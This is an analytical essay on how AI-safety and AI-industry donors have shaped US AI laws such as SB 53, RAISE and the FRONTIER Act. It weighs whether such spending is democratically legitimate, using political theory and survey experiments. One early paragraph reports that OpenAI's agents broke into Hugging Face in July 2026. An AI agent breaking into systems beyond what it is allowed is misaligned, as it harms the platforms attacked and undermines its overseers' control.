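Broad support for regulating AI made all of these laws easier to pass, but it can't explain what they contain. People worried about jobs, cheating or electricity bills would not have asked their state senator for a rule on reporting stolen model weights. The laws address catastrophic harm from a few very large models, which is much closer to the concerns of AI-safety donors than to the public's. This is the best evidence that the money mattered, though it isn't conclusive, because well-known scientists and the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings without needing grants.

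Anger over data centres and jobs has produced a different kind of proposal, a bill to ban new data centres until Congress has passed laws on safety, jobs and electricity prices. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in this coalition and noted that Ocasio-Cortez, unlike Sanders, did not talk about human extinction when announcing the bill. Environmental groups and unions have more members and more lobbyists than safety groups do. Their anger has made it risky to side with the industry, but it may not help a bill about model evaluations.

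In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack can't explain any of the state laws, because the legislatures in California, New York and Illinois had already voted. It may have affected what followed. PYMNTS linked the Massachusetts proposal to growing concern about such agents, and *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that more members of Congress were willing to regulate. But a Democrat and a Republican had published their federal draft a month before the attack.

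The EU got stricter AI rules than any American state without expensive election campaigns. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that super PACs are neither the only nor the best way to get such laws. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. Europe has no super PACs, and election rules vary by country, so donors worked mostly through research and lobbying. The Future of Life Institute pressed for the act to cover general-purpose models, while France, Germany and Italy argued late in the negotiations for letting developers regulate themselves. ChatGPT's release halfway through the negotiations probably helped the institute more than its budget did. In Britain, where the law limits campaign spending and bans political advertising on television, Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most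 powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

### Which of the surviving laws are exposed?

The durability checklist gives mixed results for the four state laws that remain:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | Colorado's replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would lose from repeal? | Few people with influence | Few people with influence | Audit firms, from 2028 | Consumers, who are hard to organise |
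| Have companies paid to comply? | Yes | Partly, because its rules match California's | Partly, but not yet for audits | Not much |
| Can the state enforce it? | Yes | From January 2027 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | From January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| Might problems appear before benefits? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if audits prove costly or trivial | Possibly |
| Did both parties vote for it? | Mostly Democrats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
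| Easiest way to empty it | Narrow what counts as an incident | Raise the revenue threshold | Delay the audits | Narrow which tools it covers |

Congress is the main threat to the first three. A federal safety law would almost certainly override them, because industry donors won't support one that leaves them in place and the Public First network has said it would accept an override in return for adequate safeguards. Colorado's law is safer from Congress because the FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules on how businesses use AI. It faces more risk in court, where xAI's case could still delay it.

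If a court accepted that Colorado's disclosure rules compelled speech, an AI company could try the same argument against a law that requires it to publish a safety plan.

Illinois's law is at greater risk of being weakened by amendment than the other two states' laws. Its audits don't start until 2028, so TechNet's members have more than a year to ask for a delay or an easier standard. Until then, audit firms will earn little from the law and have little financial reason to defend it. SB 53 has less in it that a large developer would want removed, because complying costs such a company little. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three state laws together already amount to a national framework. Companies that have built their procedures around that framework would gain little from the repeal of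 SB 53 unless they also escaped the other states' rules.

SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 are all fragile by the strict definition of durability. The requirement to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents looks much more likely to last, because it has survived every rewrite and is also in the main federal bill.

### What more spending would probably achieve

Suppose both networks keep spending at about the 2026 level and no AI accident kills people or shuts down a major service. These are rough odds for federal law by the end of 2028. They are judgements from a small number of cases, not the output of a model:

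| Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| No federal law on the safety of the most powerful models | 50% |
| Disclosure, incident reports and perhaps audits, with any ban on a model needing a court first | 30% |
| The same duties, plus a power for officials to suspend a model immediately | 15% |
| State laws overridden with almost nothing in their place | 5% |

The most likely outcome is no change in policy, because most lobbying fights end that way and a change here would require a Democratic Congress and a Republican president to agree. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The last outcome is unlikely for the same reason it failed in 2025, and because Democrats will control both chambers.

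If a law does pass, it will probably require disclosure and little more. Legislators and governors have removed the strongest provisions from one state bill after another, including SB 1047's liability rules and New York's ban on releasing unsafe models. Companies object much less to publishing documents they already write. More money for safety candidates would change these odds only slightly, since few members of Congress owe their seats to such money. Money for drafting and technical advice might change them more, because the outcomes of these fights have repeatedly depended on definitions that only specialists read.

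Safety donors could also limit how strong a law they can get. If Anthropic keeps pressing for court approval and unlicensed evaluators while its money supports the main safety network, legislators may reasonably conclude that even the safety side would accept those terms. Public First could reduce this risk by publicly opposing its largest known donor, but it would risk losing that donor's money.

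Votes on AI safety have perhaps a one-in-three chance of splitting mainly along party lines by 2028. The Trump administration already attacks effective altruism by name, and most of the Republicans whom Public First backed in close races lost. If Public First gives up on Republicans, its remaining spending will look like support for a Democratic cause. But the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both had Republican support, and in July Public First announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Public First and Leading the Future also both supported Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption, the policy Leading the Future most wants.

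If Congress does nothing, the states will keep legislating. At least one more state will probably require outside audits or evaluations by the end of 2028 (about a 65% chance), because Illinois has shown that such a bill can pass almost without opposition. Industry donors could make these bills harder to pass. Meta, Google and others had put more than $20 million into state races by August 2026, and state legislators have far less money to defend themselves than members of Congress do.

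A serious accident would change all of these odds more than any plausible amount of donor spending. Congress would want to act within weeks and would probably start from an existing bill with sponsors in both parties. At present that bill is the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend a model. If Anthropic's draft or something like it had replaced that bill by then, the emergency law could be weaker than the public expected.

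## Is it legitimate for a few donors to shape AI policy?

A few rich donors can justify paying for research and open argument about AI. Their case for spending to influence which politicians win or keep their seats is much weaker, and about equally weak for AI-safety and industry donors. The public expects politicians to favour large donors, but there is little direct evidence that this expectation lowers its opinion of the resulting laws.

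### The argument from political equality

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political theorist Rob Reich starts from the premise that citizens of a democracy should have an equal opportunity for political influence. A large foundation gives its founder far more influence than other citizens have. Voters can't remove Bill Gates, and the groups that know his foundation best are often hoping for another grant. Taxpayers also share the cost. In Reich's example, a $1,000 charitable gift in 2017 cost a donor in the top tax bracket $610, because the government gave up the rest in tax. This tax subsidy applies to charitable grants for AI research and fellowships, but not to gifts to super PACs or 501(c)(4) groups, which donors can't deduct.

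Reich concludes that big philanthropy, like other forms of power, needs a justification, but he does not want to abolish foundations. In *Policy Plutocrats*, Goss (2016) found that more than half of 194 leading American philanthropists had serious policy interests, although a single $100,000 policy grant was enough to count.

Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist’s Political Problem*, makes the argument most directly relevant to AI-safety donors. Critics had long told effective altruists to spend less on things like malaria nets and more on political reform. Lechterman warned that political spending would bring its own problem:

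1. Treating people fairly in a debate means giving them the same opportunity to make their case as you give yourself.
2. Wealth is an arbitrary advantage in a debate, because having more money doesn't make your opinions more credible or your interests more important.
3. Reasonable people disagree about many of the policies effective altruists might support, and effective altruists often have more money than their opponents.
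4. If they use that money to win, they treat their opponents as obstacles and not as equals to reason with.

So a donor can wrong people by spending to promote a good policy. Lechterman compares this to shouting down an opponent at a town meeting, which is unfair even if the person shouting is right.

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings reaches a similar conclusion, but starts from the view that democracy is valuable because it lets people relate to each other as equals. Donors can damage that relationship by taking control of matters that concern everyone, or by deciding for other people what is good for them. In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), she argues that a donor's influence can be undemocratic even when the motive is public-spirited. If so, AI-safety donors' sincere fear of a catastrophe doesn't answer the objection.

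The second premise is the easiest to attack, because fame, free time and a talent for speaking are also arbitrary advantages, and few people think a democracy must cancel them all. But the size of the advantage matters. A retired person with time to write to Congress has somewhat more influence than a busy neighbour, while someone who gives a super PAC $25 million can pay for several campaigns.

Another of Lechterman's arguments, from *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), is less of a problem for AI donors. He holds that major social outcomes are fully legitimate only if they come from collectively authorised decisions. A foundation that runs schools by itself may fail that test. California's SB 53 passes it more easily, because elected legislators voted for it and an elected governor signed it. The objection about unequal influence remains, since donors helped decide which bill those officials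 considered.

### Lessig's argument about dependence

The law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that political money has corrupted Congress as an institution, even if no member ever takes a bribe. He reasons in *What an Originalist Would Understand “Corruption” to Mean* (2014) that the people who wrote the US Constitution wanted Congress to depend "on the people alone", in James Madison's phrase, but candidates now also depend on a very small group of funders, whose interests differ from those of the people.

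This matters in law because the Supreme Court lets governments limit political money to prevent corruption, but not to make influence more equal. Richard Hasen, another law professor, thinks reformers should stop disguising an argument about equality as one about corruption. Lessig replied in *Corrupt and Unequal, Both* (2015) that the two problems are distinct. Guy-Uriel Charles also criticised Lessig in *Corruption Temptation* (2014), arguing that Lessig's real concern was that wealth had become a condition of taking part in politics.

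A hypothetical case supports Lessig on this point. Suppose a lottery picked 1,000 citizens and only they could fund campaigns. They would have far more influence than other citizens, but they would want roughly what the public wants, so politicians who depended on them would have little reason to neglect everyone else. This would mostly resolve Lessig's complaint but not Lechterman's.

Lessig's argument only partly applies to AI money. Few members of Congress owe their seats to either AI network, and a member who loses the support of one can often turn to the other. The argument applies better when one network pays for much of a candidate's advertising in an open primary, or when a legislator drops a bill for fear of an attack. In both cases, a few donors matter to the politician in a way that ordinary constituents don't.

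### Can donors justify spending to offset other donors?

Lechterman allows an exception that AI-safety donors could use. He borrows it from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that foreign states should normally stay out of a civil war but may step in to counteract another foreign power. Similarly, donors might be justified in offsetting the undue influence of a powerful industry, such as tobacco companies marketing cigarettes in poor countries. The Public First network, which formed to oppose a richer rival, fits this description well.

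But the exception covers only enough spending to restore the balance, and each side can claim to be doing that by choosing which money to count. By Transformer's count, super PACs that favour stricter rules outspent the industry's by about $16.5 million in congressional races. If lobbying counts too, the industry probably spent more, because four technology companies spent about three times that difference on lobbying Congress in 2025 alone. Industry donors could reply that safety donors had been funding AI policy work for years before Leading the Future existed.

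Even perfectly matched spending would make donors equal only to each other. It would help legislators somewhat, because they would hear an answer to each side's claims and depend less on either. Other citizens would gain much less. For example, if both donor networks would accept federal pre-emption on the right terms, neither represents a voter who wants states to keep full control of AI law. Donors whose spending is offset can therefore reasonably argue that they aren't overpowering their opponents, but this does little to answer the objection that they have more say than everybody else.

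### Speaking for people who can't speak

Some interests are hard to organise around, however many people share them. Goss notes that wealthy donors fund groups that amplify people who lack organisations of their own. Future people are the extreme case. They can't vote, protest or give money, so they would have no influence even if all living citizens had equal influence. On this view, donors who speak for them reduce an inequality that elections don't address.

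This is a good reason to make sure that somebody argues for future people, but it doesn't show that a particular donor represents them. Future people can't choose their spokesman or dismiss one who gets their interests wrong. They also have an interest in AI's benefits as well as in avoiding its dangers, so an investor who expects AI to cure diseases can claim to speak for them too.

Claiming to act for others may raise the standard a donor has to meet. Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, argue that it is especially disrespectful to exclude people from a decision while claiming to promote their interests. Their example is an HIV programme that the Gates Foundation launched in Botswana in 2000. AIDS deaths fell significantly by 2005, but deaths among children and pregnant women rose. Critics suspected that the programme's higher salaries had drawn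 doctors away from primary care. They also complained that the programme had excluded elected officials from its decisions.

By that standard, someone who says a law will protect humanity owes people more of a say than a company that openly wants higher profits does. Both AI networks say they are serving the public, so both should give people that greater say. The workers, parents and small developers whom these laws affect can take part, even though future people can't.

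### Paying for ideas that governments won't try

Reich defends foundations by arguing that their lack of accountability is an advantage. Elected officials need results before the next election, and voters punish them for failed experiments. Companies need profits. A foundation can spend decades on a risky idea and, if it works, offer it to the public. Andrew Carnegie helped pay for more than 1,500 public libraries on the condition that towns contributed too, and towns later took over the full cost. Reich calls this an audition, since the public decides whether to adopt what the donor has tried.

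AI-safety grants fit this defence unusually well in that donors paid for research on catastrophic risks when few governments were interested, and legislators could later use or ignore the results. But the grants fit badly with Reich's expectation that many foundations will try different things, which improves the chance that one of them finds something useful. AI safety has depended heavily on a few funders, so a mistake by the largest could spread through much of the field, and experts who depend on its grants may hesitate to point it out.

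The defence doesn't extend to super PACs. Legislators can judge the ideas in a study for themselves, whoever funded it, but a donor who funds election campaigns helps choose those legislators. Paying for a congressional fellow or a draft bill falls in between. It is easier to defend if other people can read the draft and learn who paid for it. They couldn't do so with the licensing plan that RAND's Jeff Alstott asked congressional staff to keep off the public internet.

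### Does it help if the public agrees?

AI-safety donors can point out that most Americans want more regulation of AI. This separates them from the school reformers Lechterman criticises. The Gates, Broad and Walton foundations promoted competition and performance-based evaluation in public schools, although surveys found that ordinary people were much less likely than the wealthy to support market-based reforms. Donors who help a majority overcome a rich minority seem to serve democracy. Saunders-Hastings herself notes that powerful economic interests often capture public institutions, and that rules requiring more than a simple majority can block what most people want.

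Public agreement with donors weakens the complaint that they are overruling the public, but it doesn't remove the complaint about their power. Lechterman mentions the old example of a kind despot who rarely interferes with his subjects but still controls them, because he could change his mind. Likewise, a donor who spends $20 million on a popular cause this year could spend as much on an unpopular one next year.

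The agreement is also less specific than donors suggest. Polls show support for regulating AI, not for a particular revenue threshold or definition of an incident. Donors choose which popular worry gets a drafted bill and a lobbying campaign. Most Americans oppose a data centre in their own area, for example, but the largest safety donors have funded other things. A donor who would keep spending even if public opinion changed is relying on being right rather than on public support, and should defend the spending on that basis.

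Industry donors can also defend their spending by appealing to the public's judgment. In *Speech Equality's Crushing Weight*, the law professor Derek Muller asks what is so dangerous about a billionaire who speaks loudly. Speech is meant to persuade people, and the voters still decide. This is a strong defence of an advertisement that argues for one national AI rulebook and names its funders. It is much weaker for most of the AI networks' advertisements, which didn't mention AI, because voters can't weigh an argument they haven't heard. It is weaker still for spending meant to deter legislators, because a legislator who changes a vote to avoid a $5 million attack has learned nothing new about AI.

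### When the feared harm is enormous

The last defence is that equality matters less when millions of lives are at stake. Lechterman accepts a similar argument for foreign aid. He writes that in a dire emergency people may trade some respect for a better chance of survival, but the donor must explain why no more respectful way of helping would work.

Donors on both sides can defend their influence with large estimates of the lives at stake. Suppose a safety donor believes that a campaign would reduce the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by one in a million. If so, it would save 8,000 lives on average. An industry donor might believe that AI will eventually prevent 5% of all deaths, and that the same campaign would delay this by one day. About 170,000 people die every day, so the delay would lead to about 8,500 more deaths. Nobody knows whether either estimate is close to correct,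 and small changes in the assumptions would reverse which is larger. Climate campaigners and opponents of abortion could make similar calculations. If a large enough estimate justified unequal influence, anyone with strong beliefs and a lot of money could justify theirs.

The size of the harm should still count, because it gives donors a stronger reason to speak and legislators a stronger reason to listen. To justify more than that, donors would need evidence that opponents could check, and would have to show that ordinary politics could not respond in time. AI-safety donors have some of that evidence, because independent scientists and the heads of AI companies share their fear. It is harder for them to show that ordinary politics is too slow, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic risk, and the EU did so without super PACs. Those laws may be too weak,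 but democratic politics exists to settle that kind of disagreement.

### Who profits from the rules?

Conflicts of interest are another problem, because a donor who profits from a rule is a less reliable judge of whether the rule is good. Each side accuses the other of having such conflicts.

Critics of AI-safety donors say that safety rules protect established AI companies. If safety plans, auditors and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of it on them, but a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend only 0.05%. Something similar happened after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

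The AI laws that passed mostly avoid this by exempting smaller companies, as New York's does with its revenue threshold. The charge was stronger against the licensing proposals of 2023, which could have kept new companies out altogether. Laws with thresholds could still hurt a company just above the threshold, or a large rival that had spent little on safety. Anthropic has a motive to seek an unfair advantage through safety rules, but the evidence that they give it one is thin.

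Critics of industry donors say that light rules make investors richer. This charge rests on fewer assumptions, because audits, lawsuits and delayed releases all cost money. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center. If strict rules reduced either company's value by 1%, its owners would lose about $10 billion, more than 50 times the roughly $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors have given for the 2026 elections. Industry lobbying has also helped remove provisions that could have cost developers a lot of money, such as liability and bans on releasing unsafe models.

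But the same calculation applies to Anthropic's owners. The clearest sign of self-interest in Anthropic's lobbying is its leaked draft bill, which would have required the government to win in court before blocking a dangerous model. That is a reason to suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak, the opposite of what its critics usually allege. There is also an innocent explanation, because the government had just forced the company to withdraw two models, and a court would protect any developer from officials who abused that power.

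None of this shows that a donor is insincere. Someone who believes that AI will do enormous good has reason both to invest in it and to oppose strict rules, and someone who fears it might start a company to build it more carefully. Their beliefs could explain their investments as easily as their investments could explain their beliefs. The best evidence of a donor's motives comes from cases where their stated reason and financial interest conflict. The FRONTIER Act is such a case for Leading the Future. It would replace many state laws with one national standard, as the network wants, but it would also impose strict duties and create a power to suspend models. It should therefore appeal much more to a donor who objects mainly to fifty sets of rules than to one who objects mainly to the cost of regulation.

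Outsiders can't apply such a test to donors they can't identify, which is a problem for both networks but a bigger one for Public First. Removing every conflict of interest also wouldn't answer Lechterman's objection, because a donor with no financial stake would still have far more influence than other citizens.

### Does big money lower trust?

In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court asserted that voters would not lose faith in democracy just because donors seemed to have influence over politicians or easy access to them. The Court cited no evidence, so *Rhetoric and Reality* (Brown and Martin, 2015) tested the claim with two experiments on a national survey panel in June and August 2014, each with more than 1,100 participants.

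In the first experiment, participants read an invented news story about a senator running for re-election. He chaired a committee that was considering an expensive car safety requirement. The story said that he had received money from either Ford or a nonprofit safety group, and gave the amount as $10,000, as $1 million or not at all. Participants then judged whether he would vote against his constituents' wishes, whether he would give the donor's interests more weight, and whether the donor expected influence. Brown and Martin combined the answers into a score from −6 (no faith in the senator) to 6 (complete faith). Averaged across both donors, the scores were:

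| Donation in the story | June | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | −2.2 | −2.5 |
| Amount not given | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| $1 million | −2.8 | −2.8 |

The larger gift lowered faith in the senator by a small but statistically significant amount, about half a point in June and a third of a point in August on a 12-point scale. People already expected the senator to favour a donor who had given $10,000.

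Brown and Martin conclude that donations damage faith in democracy even when there is no bribe. Their experiment can't fully support this because every version of the story included a donation, so there is no way to tell how much of the low score was due to money and how much to a general distrust of politicians. The size of the donation also had no clear effect on whether people said they would vote, stay informed, donate or write to their senator.

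Whether the money came from Ford or from the safety group made no significant difference overall, which should worry AI-safety donors. If the same is true of AI, voters will be about as suspicious of a politician who takes a large sum from people worried about catastrophe as of one who takes it from investors.

The second experiment is closer to how super PACs work. Participants read about an interest group that had made a film attacking a Senate candidate, either together with his opponent or without the opponent's knowledge. They judged how far the opponent would do what the group wanted if elected, on a scale from −4 (completely) to 4 (not at all). The average in June was −1.1 when the two had worked together and −0.4 when they hadn't, and the August results were similar. Independence reassured people, but these participants were told that the group had acted alone. Voters who suspect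 that a real super PAC is coordinating with a candidate may be less reassured.

Other research suggests that money has little effect on trust in government as a whole. Brown and Martin cite Nathaniel Persily and Kelli Lammie, who argued in 2004 that campaign finance has little to do with changes in how corrupt Americans think their government is. In *Campaign Finance and American Democracy* (2020), David Primo and Jeffrey Milyo compared states with different campaign finance laws and found that stricter laws did little or nothing to raise trust in state government. These findings can all be true. People may distrust a senator after reading about a $1 million gift, but few follow campaign finance closely enough for a change in the rules to alter their view of government.

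### Do people blame the law or the system?

Brown and Martin asked about politicians, so their results can't show whether a donor's involvement makes people less willing to accept a law. The closest evidence comes from cases where a policy was linked to a name. In the Hungarian experiment, George Soros's endorsement pushed government supporters and opponents further apart but barely changed overall support for a policy. The Common Core polled worse when the question used its name, though people associated that name with the Obama administration as well as Bill Gates.

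Both examples involve names that politicians had spent years attacking. Most people could not name a donor behind SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so any distrust caused by AI money is probably directed mostly at politicians or Congress in general, not at the laws. That could change if a party made "effective altruism" or "Big Tech" as familiar as Soros, and the Trump administration has begun trying to do this with "effective altruism". Support for the laws would then probably split by party more than it fell overall.

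Researchers could test this directly by describing the same AI law to all participants and telling randomly chosen groups that safety donors, industry donors, both or neither had paid for the campaign behind it. They would then ask separately whether participants supported the law, whether companies should have to obey it, and whether they trusted the legislature that passed it. If only trust in the legislature fell, donors would be damaging a shared institution while the laws they backed stayed popular, and they would have little selfish reason to stop.

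## How can donors and lawmakers reduce the cost to legitimacy?

Donors can make their influence easier to defend by naming large funders before people vote and by giving membership groups a real say over the money. Neither step is sure to make donors more popular, and both require them to give up some influence. Lawmakers can require earlier and fuller disclosure, but courts have repeatedly struck down limits on gifts to super PACs.

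### Naming funders before the vote

A 501(c)(4) group may publish its donors even though no law requires it to. Public First Action could post each large gift within two days and accept election money only from donors who agree to be named. The secrecy matters more as the sums grow. Axios reported that the group sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026.

Some donors would have reason to refuse to be named. In 2014, Brendan Eich resigned as head of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, after less than two weeks in the job because of an outcry over $1,000 he had given in 2008 to the campaign for Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. AI-safety donors now also face an administration that attacks effective altruism by name. A disclosure threshold of $10,000, for example, would protect ordinary supporters and still identify the people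 with the most influence.

Experiments suggest that naming donors also makes ads slightly less effective, because unfamiliar groups lose an advantage once viewers learn who paid. Disclosure doesn't necessarily win goodwill. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs, and its opponents built their campaign around those names. Disclosure mainly helps with justified authority, because voters and reporters can check who the donors are and what they want.

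### Hard money from Anthropic's staff

Donors can also make many capped gifts instead of a few huge ones. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations totalling more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth just over $300,000.

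A dollar of hard money usually does more for a candidate than a dollar of super PAC money. The campaign decides the message and can spend the money on staff or events as well as ads. Broadcasters must also charge candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, while super PACs pay the market price.

Anthropic's staff did not give up large gifts, however. Later figures from Transformer's campaign finance tracker include both kinds:

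| Recipient | Kind | Gifts from Anthropic staff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | Super PAC | 6 | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC | Super PAC supporting Alex Bores | 6 | $790,000 |
| AnthroPAC | The company's PAC, which takes capped gifts from staff | 384 | $360,074 |
| Alex Bores | Campaign | 80 | $263,000 |
| Scott Wiener | Campaign | 69 | $202,199 |
| Manny Rutinel | Campaign | 68 | $191,863 |

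The 12 gifts to super PACs came to six times as much as the 217 gifts to the three campaigns.

Whether the $880,000 is less concentrated than one large cheque depends on the concern. If the concern is that a politician relies on one person, the caps help a lot. No Anthropic employee could give Bores's campaign more than $7,000, so none could have made it fail by withdrawing support.

A few people still gave a disproportionate share of the money. The three biggest donors gave over $285,000, about a third of the total. The largest gave over $146,000. If all of that went to campaigns, it supported at least 21 candidates, because a donor can give each candidate at most $7,000. Giving to that many candidates is legal because the Supreme Court ended the overall limit on one person's gifts to candidates in 2014.

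Economists' measure of concentration can be applied to donors by squaring each donor's share of the total, adding up the squares, and dividing one by the sum. The result is the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. It is about 21 if everyone outside the top three gave the same amount, and lower if they gave different amounts. But if the employees count as a single bloc because they share an employer, the result is one donor.

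It is reasonable to treat Anthropic's employee donors as close to a bloc. Many own shares in the company, and a bill that threatened it would give all those shareholders a reason to object at once. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep". At OpenAI, by contrast, the employees who gave the most supported Bores while their president, Greg Brockman, was funding the campaign against him, so they clearly weren't giving on the company's behalf. Anthropic says its employees donate as private citizens. They may be just as sincere, but their gifts aren't evidence of it, because they and their employer want much the same thing.

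So these gifts are less concentrated in the way that matters for a politician's independence, but they represent almost as narrow a range of interests. The same sum from 70 people at 70 employers would be much easier to defend. The gifts also do little for political equality, since few Americans can spare $3,500 for a candidate.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that capped "hard money" donations may attract less criticism than super PAC money. They still attract some. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported on a much smaller sum because the state's legislators were considering AI safety rules at the time. In a debate, Jack Schlossberg told Bores that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026), though super PAC spending gave Schlossberg far more grounds for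 that criticism than the capped donations did.

### Paying for research but not candidates

A donor can fund studies, drafting and public education without spending on elections, though this means giving up the power to reward and punish politicians. This kind of spending is the easiest to justify, but critics can still attack it, as they did with Pew, RAND and the Horizon fellowships, none of which funded candidates.

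A restriction on election spending also has to cover the whole organisation. Anthropic restricted its own gifts to Public First Action, but the group could still spend other donors' money on elections. A donor who wants more separation from election spending can fund a charity that has no political arm.

Executives can undo a company's restraint through their own political activity. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and has no employee-funded PAC. But Brockman became one of Leading the Future's main donors, and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that he had helped set it up. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure by companies, told Inc. (2026) that gifts by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". A company that wants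 people to believe it is neutral would need a rule for its senior executives too. Such a rule would limit their political freedom, and a company can't easily impose it on a founder.

### Sharing control with groups that have members

Unlike a rich donor, unions, churches and parents' groups can offer members who can leave or vote out their leaders. Guardrails Alliance presents itself as this kind of coalition. Its *Who we are* describes "a big tent" of union members worried about their jobs, parents worried about their children, AI safety researchers and progressives. Jenkins adds that the group advertises support from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Gage names two unions among its funders, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

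Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Thomas told WIRED that the group had no large corporate donors. In October it announced $1.2 million of advertising against two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

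This describes who supports the group, but control depends on who picks the targets. A union that can veto an endorsement has a share of that control, which it wouldn't get by only giving money and its name. Donors who want to share power could give to a fund whose board is elected by its member organisations, and accept that the board will sometimes choose badly. They could also adopt a matching requirement like the one in the tobacco campaign, where state coalitions had to match lobbying money with funds from other sources. An AI donor could match only what member groups contribute from their dues, which would limit the donor's influence and test whether anyone else cared enough to pay.

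Sharing control would also change the policy. A board of teachers and parents would probably put jobs and children ahead of rules on stolen model weights. Unions also disagree with each other. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many see reasons to back the AI industry. Construction unions, for instance, gain work from data centres. Donors who think one narrow risk matters more than everything else will find this hard to accept, but if the coalition always agreed with them, they wouldn't be sharing control.

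A coalition may also lean towards one party. In October a sister organisation, Guardrails Action, joined progressive groups in warning candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). That may suit union members, but it makes Republican support harder to win.

### Refusing money from AI companies

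QuitGPT, which organises a boycott of ChatGPT, also runs *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign that asks politicians to reject money from Leading the Future. More than 50 groups have joined the campaign. Its pledge is a reasonable tactic against Leading the Future but a poor general rule about AI money, because it covers only that network. A politician can sign it and still accept help from Public First.

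A consistent rule on AI donations would cover every AI company, its senior executives and any group they mainly fund. It would cost safety candidates more than industry candidates, because Leading the Future could still raise money from investors, while Public First would lose Anthropic's $40 million. A rule that also covered ordinary staff would have cost Bores at least $263,000.

No good study measures whether a pledge to refuse certain donations wins trust or votes. Dozens of Democrats who won House seats in 2018 had promised to refuse corporate PAC money, but many were challengers, whom corporate PACs rarely fund. The promise also didn't stop executives from giving as individuals. A pledge is more convincing when the politician has something to lose by making it.

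### Supporting both parties

Giving to both parties can keep a policy from becoming associated with only one. By July 2026, the Public First network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans, according to Citation Needed. About $13 million of the Democratic total went to Bores, and without him the network spent more on Republicans than on Democrats. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported a further effort that month to win over conservatives.

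The obvious drawback of donating to both parties is that donors help elect people they disagree with on most other subjects. Most of the Republicans Public First backed in close races lost, so it gained few new allies in return. The best evidence for the strategy comes from legislatures. Illinois passed its audit law almost unanimously, and a Republican co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, though neither result shows that the donations were responsible.

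People may also see gifts across party lines as favour-seeking. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, notes that Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC as Anthropic was trying to improve relations with the Trump administration, and that his earlier donations had not gone to Republicans. Brown also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Agreement on policy could explain the gift to Blackburn, who as a senator had helped defeat the federal freeze on state AI laws. Donors could reduce suspicion by publishing their criteria for supporting candidates and applying them to both parties. Donors who keep supporting Republicans after the party loses control of Congress can more credibly claim to be acting on principle.

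### Faster disclosure and original sources

Lawmakers could close the gap in timing by extending to super PACs a rule that already applies to candidates. In the last weeks before an election, a federal campaign must report any gift of $1,000 or more within 48 hours. Super PACs face no such deadline, and some form so late that voters learn who their donors are only after the votes are counted. A 48-hour rule would have revealed Public First's $2 million transfer to Latino Victory Fund before Colorado's primary. It would add little work, since committees already report large advertising purchases that quickly.

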